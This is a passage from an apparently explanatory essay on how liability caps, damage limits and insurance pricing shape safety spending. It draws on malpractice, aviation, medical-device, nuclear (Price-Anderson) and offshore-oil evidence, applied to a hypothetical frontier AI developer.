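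When Viscusi wrote, 18 of the 46 states that allowed punitive damages explicitly prohibited companies from insuring against those arising from their own actions. Such bans matter because Weil wants the law to require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, so that a cautious insurer has a say before deployment. If the policy cannot cover near-miss charges, the insurer has no reason to care about the largest risks, and the developer can pay no more than its own assets allow.

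Legislatures could solve this by allowing insurance for near-miss charges. Weil's proposal would charge even well-meaning developers for creating risk, whereas the bans are usually meant to stop wrongdoers from using insurance to avoid punishment. The charge can also work without insurance if the developer has enough money to pay it, as in the running example when near misses are ten times as common as catastrophes.

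## What happened to safety and research when liability was reduced

In the accident model, a firm with less to lose spends less on safety. Economists have tested this prediction by studying what happened after American legislatures limited liability. If a law protects some doctors or manufacturers but not others, for reasons unrelated to how careful they are, economists can use the unprotected group to estimate what would have happened without the law. Many of the best of these natural experiments come from medicine, because states capped malpractice damages at different times and hospitals keep detailed records of patient outcomes.

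### Damage caps and births

The most debated reform is a cap on noneconomic damages, which compensate for nonfinancial losses such as pain and suffering. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) used birth records from 1989 to 2001 to compare births in the same county before and after its state changed its liability laws, adjusting for national and state-specific trends.

After a state capped noneconomic damages, C-sections rose by about 5%. Preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding and problems with anesthesia, rose by about 6%. The caps had no detectable effect on the babies' Apgar scores, a quick rating of a newborn's health.

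The accident model predicts more complications when doctors face less liability. The rise in C-sections is more surprising, because many people blame unnecessary surgery on doctors' fear of lawsuits. Currie and MacLeod point out that a C-section pays about twice as much as a normal delivery and takes less of the doctor's time, so some doctors have a reason to perform too many. Surgery carries risks such as infection. The threat of a lawsuit over a botched operation seems to have helped restrain these doctors, and the caps weakened that threat.

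Another reform had the opposite effect. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, a patient injured by several people could collect all the damages from any one of them. If a doctor and a nurse both made mistakes, the patient would often seek the full amount from the hospital that employed the nurse, because it had the most money. Some states changed the rule so that only a defendant responsible for at least half of the harm could owe the full amount. C-sections then fell by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%. The change tied what each defendant owed more closely to its own mistakes, without giving patients any new damages to claim.

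The timing of the effects makes them more convincing. A new cap doesn't cover earlier injuries, so doctors have no reason to change their behavior before it starts, and Currie and MacLeod found no sign that they did. But if a court strikes down a cap as unconstitutional, doctors can owe full damages for injuries that happened while the cap was in force, so a doctor who expects such a ruling has reason to be more careful right away. C-sections did fall in the year before courts removed caps. As further evidence, the reforms had no effect on complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births.

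The evidence that caps increased complications is weaker, because the estimate became much less precise when Currie and MacLeod left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. They also estimated that a cap of $1.6 million or more would have almost no effect on C-sections (the average cap was about $474,000). This result was only marginally significant, but it fits the theory, in which a cap matters only if it is lower than what the defendant would otherwise pay.

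Doctors personally pay very little toward malpractice claims. Insurance covers most claims in full, and a doctor's premium depends on specialty and location rather than personal record. Currie and MacLeod think doctors fear lawsuits because they take time, cause stress and damage a doctor's reputation, since every malpractice payment goes into a national database that hospitals can search. On this view, caps on damages affect doctors mainly by making fewer lawsuits worth bringing.

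### Injuries in hospitals

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospitals had more preventable injuries after states capped noneconomic damages. An earlier version, which Nora Freeman Engstrom described in a 2015 review for the law journal Jotwell, compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 that did not. A broad range of preventable injuries rose by 10–15% in the five states. Safety got worse gradually, and deaths did not measurably rise.

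Engstrom found it somewhat surprising that safety got worse at all, because negligent doctors bear so little of the cost of their mistakes. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims receives no payment, so a negligent injury leads to a payment less than 2% of the time. At that rate, the multiplier formula for punitive damages would set awards at about 60 times the harm.

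One possible explanation is that doctors respond to the perceived risk of a lawsuit, which may be much higher than the real risk. Hospital managers may also have slowly cut back on training or safety staff once lawsuits became cheaper, which would explain why injuries rose gradually. But Zabinski and Black measured injuries, not safety budgets, so this is a guess.

The five-state study measured injuries from hospital billing records, which miss some of them. Its researchers acknowledged that some other change in health care or regulation could have caused the rise in all five states. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* uses national surveys of hospital discharges from 1979 to 2005 and of health behavior from 1987 to 2008, and concludes that liability plays at most a modest role in improving care. The two findings may not differ much, since a 10% rise in errors that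 seldom kill anyone could reasonably count as a modest effect.

### Patients who cannot sue

A cap leaves some liability in place, but U.S. federal law prevents active-duty service members from suing at all over treatment by military doctors in a hospital on a base. Their families and military retirees can sue over treatment in the same hospital, and every patient in the Military Health System can sue over treatment in a civilian one.

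Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared the treatment of active-duty patients on base, where they could not sue, with their treatment off base, where they could. They subtracted the corresponding difference for patients who could sue in both places, which should reflect other differences between military and civilian hospitals. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital patients by about 5%. According to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm in patients' deaths, readmissions or similar outcomes.

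Patients' choice of hospital might have been related to how ill they were, so Frakes and Gruber also studied the closure of 15 base hospitals, which sent many service members to civilian hospitals where they could sue. After the closures, active-duty patients received about 3–4% more treatment relative to other patients in the same areas. Leaving out any one base did not change the main findings.

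The evidence on spending is stronger than the evidence that nobody was hurt. Frakes and Gruber report that about 1.5% of hospital stays involved a patient-safety incident. If immunity raised that rate by 10%, the low end of Zabinski and Black's estimate, there would be only about 15 more incidents per 10,000 stays. Military and civilian hospitals also differ in quality. Frakes, Gruber and Justicz (2023), in *Public and Private Options in Practice*, found notably better outcomes for births off base. The comparison with families and retirees corrects for this only if the quality gap is the same for them as for service members.

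The comparison would also miss some precautions. Families and retirees can still sue a base hospital, so it has a reason to prevent infections and train its staff properly, and active-duty patients benefit from those precautions too. The study is good at detecting choices a doctor makes for each patient, such as whether to order a scan, but much worse at detecting how safe the hospital is as a whole.

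### Why the medical results differ

When doctors fear lawsuits, they seem to order more tests but perform fewer C-sections. An extra scan gives the doctor something to show a jury, and somebody else usually pays for it. An unnecessary C-section earns the doctor more money but could injure the patient and lead to a lawsuit. Whether liability increases or reduces treatment therefore depends on whether the treatment is more likely to prevent a lawsuit or to cause one.

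The effect of reducing liability also depends on how doctors are paid. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, so they have less to gain from additional procedures. Currie and MacLeod cite a 1996 study by Kessler and McClellan, which found that liability reforms reduced medical costs for elderly heart patients without making their health significantly worse. That result is close to Frakes and Gruber's. Doctors treating heart patients may have been ordering tests and procedures mainly to protect themselves.

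Engstrom notes that earlier research concentrated on deaths and on the period immediately after a reform. If caps gradually lead to more mistakes that are rarely fatal, such research would miss the effect.

The medical studies suggest that liability prevents some injuries, but that part of the extra spending it prompts buys protection in court and does little for patients. This fits the theory that negligence law rewards precautions a court can observe. Medical records show which tests a doctor ordered, but usually little about how attentive the doctor was during a delivery.

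### Accidents outside medicine

Economists have also studied how reducing liability affects drivers. From the 1970s, some places adopted no-fault insurance, which pays for injuries in car accidents without a lawsuit over who was to blame. Engstrom reports that some researchers found a marked increase in traffic deaths in New Zealand and Quebec, which had pure no-fault systems, while others found no effect in American states. After nearly a dozen studies, it is still unclear whether no-fault insurance increases traffic deaths. Careless drivers also risk their own lives, so liability may add little to their caution.

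Evidence on other accidental deaths seems to contradict the accident model. Economists compared American death rates from accidents not involving motor vehicles before and after states reformed their liability laws. Deaths fell where states capped noneconomic damages, limited product liability or required stronger evidence for punitive damages. Overall, they linked reforms made between 1981 and 2000 to an estimated 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggested that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people buy more of them. People may also take more care if they expect less compensation.

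This could happen, but the figure of 24,000 deserves caution. In the study, reform of the collateral-source rule was associated with more deaths. That rule stops a defendant from telling the jury that the victim's own insurance has already paid for some of the loss. Currie and MacLeod expect its reform to work like a damage cap, since both reduce what defendants pay. If lower liability saved lives by making safety products cheaper, this reform should have saved lives too. States often passed several reforms together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Currie and MacLeod also found errors in the lists of reforms that researchers commonly used, and they warn that grouping different reforms can hide opposing effects.

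A 1994 law on small aircraft shows more clearly how victims change their behavior. Annual sales of small aircraft in the United States had fallen from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while lawsuits against manufacturers had multiplied. Manufacturers could be sued over planes they had built decades earlier. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally exempts manufacturers from liability for defects in aircraft more than 18 years old.

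Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cutoff to find that the end of the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Most of the fall seems to have come from modest changes in how much and what kind of flying people did, though owners also retired older planes. Owners and pilots had more reason to avoid a crash once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay for it. Economists call the earlier lack of care moral hazard, because it came from knowing that someone else would bear part of the loss.

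The study is unusually good evidence of how the exemption affected the planes' users, but very poor evidence of how it affected manufacturers. Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the manufacturers had built the exempt planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them. The law could therefore change only what owners and pilots did with those planes. Manufacturers also remained liable for newer planes, so they still had a reason to design those well. The study therefore does not show that exempting manufacturers makes them build safer planes.

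According to AVweb's *GARA*, the Act has exceptions under which manufacturers can still owe damages to people on the ground and to patients being flown for medical treatment. Manufacturers also lose the exemption if they knowingly misled the federal aviation regulator. People on the ground can do nothing to make the plane safer, so limiting their right to sue would not have encouraged them to take more care.

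### Research and new products

Liability can also change which products a company develops. A company that fears lawsuits may invest in finding a safer design, or it may decide not to sell the product at all, which also reduces injuries but doesn't add to safety investment.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) studied large American manufacturers. At low to moderate levels of expected liability, companies with higher liability costs did more research on products, but at very high levels the effect became negative. At the average level, liability raised the ratio of research spending to company size by 15%. Liability affected research on new products more than research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense because courts had increasingly held companies liable for defective designs.

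This study compared companies at roughly the same time, which is weaker evidence than a change in the law would provide. Companies that do a lot of research may sell more unfamiliar products and therefore pay more for liability insurance, in which case the research would at least partly cause the liability costs. The negative effect at very high liability costs is harder to explain this way.

In the running example, increasing liability could first raise and then eliminate a developer's safety spending. The developer again earns $170 million a year before safety costs, is strictly liable, and can pay whatever the court orders up to the amounts below.

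| Amount the developer could lose ($ billion) | Safety spending if it stays in business ($ million a year) | Profit after safety spending and expected liability ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 120 |
| 10 | 35 | 85 |
| 20 | 69 | 51 |
| 50 | 115 | 5 |
| 100 | 150 | –30 |

Safety spending rises with the amount the developer could lose, up to about $55 billion. Beyond that, the business is unprofitable, so the developer closes and spends nothing on safety. Closing also removes the risk, which is better for society if the profit is the business's only benefit. But if the product were worth over $30 million a year more to customers than they paid for it, society would lose from the closure, even though the developer was liable for the full $100 billion harm.

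A later study of medical devices supports Viscusi and Moore's finding that liability can encourage innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) studied how caps on doctors' liability affected the companies that invent devices for them. In their summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they report that caps on noneconomic damages reduced patenting in medical instruments by roughly 14%. The data cover 1985 to 2005.

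Doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that makes mistakes less likely. A cap weakens that demand, so inventors develop fewer devices. Consistent with this, patents fell most in the medical fields where doctors were most likely to face claims. But patent counts don't measure patient safety, and the caps did not seem to affect the number of highest-quality devices. The 14% fall may therefore overstate the value of the lost inventions.

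### When suppliers leave the market

Liability had a much worse effect on research when it fell on companies that supplied materials for medical implants. After a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. DuPont still had money, but it earned little from this business compared with the potential liability. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that the increased risk to suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants. The suppliers' own patenting in polymers, the materials they made, did not change significantly.

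Large suppliers could sell the same materials to many other industries, so they withdrew from the implant market. They had little control over how an implant company used a polymer, so spending more on safety would have done little to protect them. Implant companies could not move into other markets as easily. Congress later protected suppliers through the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which lets a supplier out of most lawsuits over finished implants unless, for example, its material failed to meet the agreed specifications.

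*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) suggests a similar explanation for why some vaccine producers left the market in the 1970s and 1980s. They could capture only a small part of their products' benefit to society, so their liability was large compared with their profits. A company in that position may leave even if its product does far more good than harm.

The same paper is the most recent large study of what happens after lawsuits begin. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced more than 215,000 claims, which federal courts had grouped into 37 sets of related cases. A company involved in one of these cases was about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a new product of the same kind. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and new product applications recovered soon after it ended.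 Competitors selling the same kind of device also became less likely to apply, by about half as much.

The companies' patenting did not fall, and they kept introducing other kinds of devices at the usual rate. Safety-related patents became more common during the litigation. A smaller share of the problems reported with newly introduced devices involved deaths or injuries. That suggests the new devices were safer, but Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, and doctors might have avoided using the new ones on their sickest patients.

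The rules of litigation may explain part of the delay. A company that improves its product during a lawsuit may give the plaintiffs evidence that the old design was defective, so lawyers advise caution about redesigns. Liability had probably given the company a reason to make a safer device, but the lawsuit then encouraged it to wait before selling one. Galasso and Luo suggest shortening these cases.

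Some other problem could still have both slowed the companies down and led to the lawsuits. To address this, Galasso and Luo used a U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reporting program that unintentionally hid information from plaintiffs' lawyers. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA received 5.8 million reports of device problems through this program and did not publish them. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden ones did not. Using only the differences in litigation that came from this hidden information, Galasso and Luo again found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products. They reached the same conclusion using *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision that shielded devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many lawsuits under state law.

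The finding that only public reports made lawsuits more likely supports the concern that AI developers will hide incidents to avoid liability.

### From hospitals and aircraft to AI

The medical studies could detect fairly small changes because births and hospital injuries are so common. Nobody could measure the effect of liability on AI catastrophes this way. In the running example, limiting the developer's liability to $10 billion raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 0.05% to 0.5%. If five such developers operated independently for ten years, the chance that none of them caused a catastrophe would be about 98% without the limit and 78% with it. Researchers therefore probably couldn't detect even this tenfold increase in risk from the accident record.

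Researchers could instead measure what developers spend on safety or count smaller failures, but both measures could mislead them. Doctors who feared lawsuits ordered more tests without measurably better results, and a developer could similarly pay for evaluations that look good in court but do little to prevent a disaster. Smaller failures are useful evidence only if the precautions that prevent them also make a catastrophe less likely.

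The harms in these studies were also mostly small enough that someone could pay for them. A hospital or its insurer can usually cover a malpractice award, so a change in the law changes how much it expects to pay. The pollution studies are a better guide to how an AI developer would behave if it could pay for only a small part of a catastrophe. The medical evidence applies more directly to ordinary AI harms, such as injuries to individual users, which may become common enough to study in the same way.

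The evidence on who pays is probably easier to apply to AI than any of the percentages. The aircraft study suggests that protecting a developer from liability could make business customers more careful, if they control how they use a model and would otherwise expect the developer to pay for accidents. This protection has no similar benefit when the victims are strangers who cannot protect themselves, as most victims of a catastrophe would be. The implant cases suggest a danger in leaving developers liable. If a small company built a harmful product on a frontier model and went bankrupt, its victims would have reason to sue the model's developer. The developer might respond by supervising its customers more closely or, if it could not monitor them, by no longer serving medical companies and other risky customers, including those whose products would have saved lives.

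## Liability caps in nuclear power and offshore oil

A nuclear accident or an offshore oil spill can cause more harm than most companies could pay for, which is not true of most malpractice, so these industries are a closer match for frontier AI. Congress has capped liability in both industries, but an oil company can lose its cap through carelessness, while an American nuclear operator keeps its cap however careless it was.

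### The Price-Anderson bargain

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to persuade private companies to build reactors. A reactor's owner must cover all the damages that courts award to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out which company to blame. The owner must also carry insurance and give up most of its legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. In return, the Act caps what the industry can owe.

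According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each American reactor site must have $500 million of private insurance, which costs a single-reactor site about $1.1 million a year on average. If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if the money runs out. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the ceiling at about $16.3 billion per accident. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything above that, and the Act names no source of money. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

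No American nuclear accident has cost enough to reach the shared layer. The most expensive was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

### Incentives under a shared bill

Suppose a company's only reactor has an accident costing $16.3 billion. The insurer pays the first $500 million. The company then owes about $166 million, or 1% of the total, and can take about seven years to pay because the law limits the charge to $24.7 million a year per reactor. The owner of a reactor a thousand miles away owes the same amount. Liability to the public therefore gives the company little reason to make its reactor safer.

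*Capping Environmental Liability* (Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 2000) adds that the cap weakens the incentive to stop an accident from getting worse and encourages companies to build more reactors. It cites a vice-president of New Brunswick Power, who said in 1994 that Canada's cap had been a prerequisite for building the company's Point Lepreau plant.

The shared bill does give each owner a reason to care about the other 94 reactors. In the running example, suppose ten developers have $10 billion each, and each must pay $10 billion whenever one causes a $100 billion catastrophe. Suppose also that they earn enough to stay in business. Victims then receive full compensation. But a developer that can't influence the others still loses only $10 billion from its own catastrophe, so it spends $35 million a year on safety, as before. It also expects to pay $450 million a year for catastrophes that the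 other nine cause.

If the ten developers could agree on a safety budget and enforce it, they would choose $150 million each, the amount best for society. Safety spending and expected liability would then cost each developer $200 million a year instead of $535 million. But each would be tempted to cheat, because going back to $35 million would save it about $70 million a year, even after counting its own added liability. That would cost the other nine about $405 million in total. The shared bill therefore makes the developers safer only if they can inspect one another and impose a penalty worth more than $70 million a year on any that cheats.

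The nuclear version is much weaker. If each reactor had a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that used up the shared layer, the owner of one reactor would expect to pay about $158,000 a year, almost all of it for accidents at other reactors. The whole industry would expect to pay about $15 million a year, which would not fund much inspection.

### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because operators don't have to insure against damage above it. Nobody sells that insurance, so economists have had to estimate what it would cost.

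*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimates how much the cap on liability subsidized each reactor. Operators paid about $400,000 a year per reactor for $160 million of insurance, which suggested expected losses of about $280,000 after subtracting the insurer's costs and profit. The NRC had estimated that a worst-case accident would cause $10 billion of damage and had a yearly probability of 0.8 in a million. Dubin and Rothwell used these two estimates to fit a curve for the probability of an accident of any size, then calculated the expected damage above the cap. They valued the subsidy at $60 million a year per reactor when the cap was $560 million, and at $22 million after Congress raised it to about $7 billion in 1988.

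Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that these figures were four to ten times too high because Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts. The insurer paid the first $160 million of the cost of any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that it paid only for accidents costing less than $160 million in total. They therefore thought that none of the premium covered large accidents, and needed a higher accident rate to explain its size. The corrected estimates were $13.3 million and $2.3 million.

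Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, then found that both papers had left a term out of the formula for the curve. Restoring it nearly eliminated the subsidy, but the corrected curve implied that every year about 7% of reactors would have an accident causing over $1 million of damage outside the plant. That is about seven such accidents a year in the United States, which is plainly wrong. Horst therefore built a revised model with a more realistic accident rate and tried it with two worst cases.

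| Estimate | Worst case assumed | Yearly subsidy per reactor, $560 million cap | Yearly subsidy per reactor, cap of about $7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $10 billion | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $10 billion | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, formula corrected | $10 billion | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, revised model | $10 billion | $239,000 | $3,000 |
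| Horst, revised model | $500 billion | $5.1 million | $3.2 million |

With the higher cap, raising the worst case from $10 billion to $500 billion makes the subsidy about a thousand times larger. Horst chose the $500 billion figure arbitrarily, to test how sensitive the results were. He also quotes Heyes's warning that anyone using such results for policy should take them "heavily salted."

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineering studies of accident risk, rather than insurance premiums, to estimate the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor, or less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. It estimated that a $500 billion accident would happen three times in every 100 million years. That would account for only $15,000 a year, so either other accidents make up most of the total or the calculation contains a mistake.

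Rothwell himself later concluded that the Act had not directly subsidized the industry, according to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. Without the Act, an operator would buy what insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets, so victims might well receive less than they would from the shared layer. This is a good argument about compensation, but it also means that abolishing the cap would add less to a small operator's incentives than the subsidy estimates imply, since the operator could not pay the full damages anyway.

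If the subsidy is $2.3 million a year, a precaution that halved the risk of the largest accidents would be worth about $1.2 million a year more to an operator with no cap and enough money to pay than to a capped one, which is a small sum for a power station. On most of these estimates, the cap has probably had little effect on operators' safety spending, but this depends on worst-case accidents being as rare as the engineers believe.

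### Why American reactors became safer

In late 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include staff from other utilities visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shows the grades to the companies' chief executives but not to the public. A bad grade can also raise the plant's premium for property coverage from the industry's mutual insurer.

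INPO can put pressure on a company's leaders. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then severely criticized the utility's management and took its concerns to the board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the 2000s. AIER (2026), a free-market think tank, credits the utilities' shared best practices with improving safety. These practices probably helped, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the two effects are hard to separate.

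The shared liability layer can hardly explain why the utilities created INPO, because in 1979 an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident. The utilities had more to fear from the public and from regulators, who might have closed every plant after another meltdown. Trout thinks AI developers similarly share a reputation, so an "AI Three Mile Island" would hurt all of them. Each developer would still prefer the others to pay for preventing it.

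An operator also loses far more from a closed reactor than from a fine. Horst reports that the industry's total fines stayed below $8 million a year from 1975 to 1991. The owner of Three Mile Island paid over $1 million in fines but reportedly spent $250 million on retraining and improvements at the surviving reactor, which stayed closed for years. After a later near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC fined the owner about $6 million, while repairs and replacement electricity reportedly cost it hundreds of millions.

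The cost of lost production may also explain why reactors became safer under new owners. Around 2000, utilities whose prices the states regulated sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at the others, using measures such as fires and workers' exposure to radiation. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors produced more electricity. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of a shutdown on to its customers, but an independent company lost the revenue itself. Price-Anderson covered both kinds of owner, so the cap cannot account for the difference.

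Lei and Tsai later raised several issues with this analysis in a replication study, and Hausman (2019) responded in a short comment. Even if her result holds, it concerns fairly common problems. A plant's owner has a commercial reason to pay for precautions against fires, because they also keep the plant running, but earns almost nothing from a precaution that matters only in a once-in-a-million-years meltdown.

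At the Department of Energy's own nuclear sites, Congress relies on penalties instead of liability. The department covers all the damages a contractor owes the public, up to $16.6 billion per accident. In exchange, it can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and employees who break them knowingly and willfully can face criminal charges. A nonprofit contractor's fines can't exceed the management fee it is paid under the contract.

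Some countries set no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. Austria is one, although it requires operators to have financial security for only €406 million (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2026). Japan also had no limit when a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in 2011. The damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and the Japanese government had to help the owner pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that Japanese nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, even though liability was unlimited. One accident can't show how much worse the operator would have behaved with a cap, but the most it could pay was always far below $90 billion.

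### The Oil Pollution Act and Deepwater Horizon

Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the company responsible for an offshore well must pay the whole cost of cleaning up a spill. The Act originally capped the company's liability for other damage, such as lost income for fishermen and harm to wildlife, at $75 million, and regulators had raised the cap to about $168 million by 2023. The company loses the cap if it or a contractor caused the spill through gross negligence or willful misconduct, or by breaking a federal safety, construction or operating rule. It can also lose the cap by failing to report the spill or cooperate with the cleanup.

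On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil for 87 days. BP soon said it would not rely on the $75 million liability cap, and it agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. In 2014 a federal judge found BP had been grossly negligent. BP eventually put its total costs at more than $65 billion.

BP agreed to pay $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, a liability that the $75 million cap would have limited. That alone is 108 times the cap. Using the full $65 billion would exaggerate how far BP exceeded the cap, because much of that money went on cleanup and penalties to which the cap never applied. BP also paid a $5.5 billion civil penalty under the Clean Water Act, which sets the maximum penalty by the number of barrels spilled and roughly quadruples it for gross negligence. This penalty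 was large because it grew with the harm, whereas the state AI laws set fixed maximums.

A cap with these exceptions makes a company's liability predictable only if the company is confident that a court would find it careful. Suppose a spill would cause $8.1 billion of damage and the cap is $75 million. If the company thinks it has a 1% chance of losing the cap, its expected liability after a spill more than doubles, to about $155 million. At 10%, it is almost $880 million. The real chance after a major blowout is probably much higher than 10%, since drilling rules are detailed and a single contractor's violation can remove the cap if it caused the spill.

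The exceptions can strengthen the incentive to take care. In the running example, a developer that could pay $100 billion would spend only $35 million a year on safety under an unconditional $10 billion cap. If it lost the cap whenever it fell short of the $150 million standard of care, it would meet the standard, because that would cost about $155 million a year, including expected liability, against about $200 million for falling just short. But a developer that had only $10 billion would still spend $35 million, because it could not pay more than the cap anyway. BP could pay for its disaster, partly by selling assets and partly by spreading settlement payments over many years, but a small drilling company would have gone bankrupt.

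BP had good reason to be careful, because it was wealthy and the cap had exceptions, yet the accident happened. The judge found that BP had made risky decisions to save time and money, which suggests that the people making them gave little weight to a possible loss of tens of billions of dollars. The threat of such a loss may still have prevented other blowouts, but there is no way to count them.

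### How far the comparison with AI goes

Kierans and colleagues call nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examine, because in both the harm could exceed what the whole industry can pay. They also favor the rule that nuclear operators remain liable when inadequate security lets someone else cause harm, and would similarly hold AI developers responsible for misuse of their models. Several [proposals for AI liability](#) borrow from Price-Anderson.

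The nuclear and AI industries each have few companies, so AI developers could monitor one another at least as easily as nuclear operators do. But a smaller group has less money to pool. If five developers had $10 billion each, together they could cover only half the cost of a $100 billion catastrophe.

The worst case is much harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor's radioactive material and the number of people living nearby limit how much damage a meltdown can do, yet the nuclear studies used worst cases that differed by a factor of 50. An AI model can run in many places at once, and experts don't agree on what its worst failure would be or how likely it is. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem unclear by comparison. A legislature choosing a cap for AI would therefore have little idea how much harm would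 go uncompensated, and no long record of insurance premiums to help estimate the subsidy.

AI also changes faster than nuclear technology. Reactors run for decades, so inspectors can apply what they learn at one plant to similar plants for years. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and the new one may fail in ways the last inspection did not cover.

Causation may also be harder to prove for AI than for nuclear accidents. After a meltdown, everyone knows which plant released the radiation, and the law already determines which company must pay. If criminals used several AI models and some ordinary software to attack a power grid, a court might struggle to decide which developer had contributed, or whether the attack would have happened anyway. Legislators could name one responsible company in advance, as they did in the Price-Anderson Act, but victims would still have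 to show that its model was involved.

Competition could make mutual inspection harder too. In 2011, the national commission on the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster recommended that the oil industry create a safety institute similar to INPO, but warned that oil companies would worry more than nuclear utilities about revealing secrets to competitors. AI developers probably have even more secrets to protect. Hausman's results are mildly encouraging, because reactors did not become less safe when their new owners started selling electricity in competitive markets. But a nuclear plant has little to gain by copying another's maintenance methods, whereas an AI developer could gain a great deal from seeing how a rival trains its models.

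The NRC can also order an unsafe reactor to close, which costs its owner far more than the fines do. California's SB 53 gives the state no similar power over an AI model. If a legislature copied the nuclear cap for AI without requiring a license that regulators could suspend, it would leave out the threat that seems to have mattered most to nuclear operators.

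## How insurance turns an uncertain loss into a yearly price

Insurance lets a company exchange a loss it can't predict for a premium it can budget for, as nuclear operators do. An AI developer could insure against an enormous damages award in the same way. Whether it would then spend more or less on safety depends mainly on how much its premium falls when it becomes safer.

Before selling a policy, an insurer estimates how likely a claim is and how much it would cost. It charges a premium that covers expected claims, its own expenses and some profit. The policy sets a maximum payment, called the limit, and excludes some kinds of loss. The customer usually pays the first part of any loss, called the deductible.

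Insurance creates moral hazard, just as the prospect of payment from manufacturers did among aircraft owners. Trout describes how insurers can counter it by inspecting customers, requiring precautions, charging careful customers less, refusing to insure careless ones, or rejecting claims from customers who broke the policy's terms. A deductible also helps because it leaves some of the loss with the customer.

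### Risk-priced and flat premiums

Suppose a law caps the hypothetical developer's liability at $50 billion and requires the developer to insure the whole amount. Suppose also that the insurer knows exactly what the developer spends on safety and how much this reduces the risk, and charges only for expected claims. The developer then pays a risk-priced premium, which falls as the developer becomes safer.

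With no safety spending, the yearly risk is 1% and the premium is $500 million. The first $1 million spent on safety lowers the premium by about $10 million. The developer keeps increasing its safety spending until another $1 million would save it only $1 million, at about $115 million a year. By then the yearly risk is 0.1% and the premium is $50 million.

Under a flat premium, which stays the same whatever the developer does, safety spending saves the developer no money, so it doesn't spend any on safety. The risk stays at 1%, and the insurer has to charge $500 million a year to break even, about three times the $165 million that safety and insurance cost together under risk pricing. The developer would promise to be careful in return for a lower premium, but an insurer that can't check has no reason to believe the promise.

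Real insurers fall somewhere in between because they can observe only some precautions. The next table shows what happens when the premium reflects only part of each change in expected claims. The insurer still breaks even in each row.

| Share of each change in expected claims that reaches the premium | Safety spending ($ million a year) | Yearly risk | Premium ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
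| All | 115 | 0.1% | 50 |
| Half | 80 | 0.2% | 100 |
| One-fifth | 35 | 0.5% | 250 |
| One-tenth or less | 0 | 1% | 500 |

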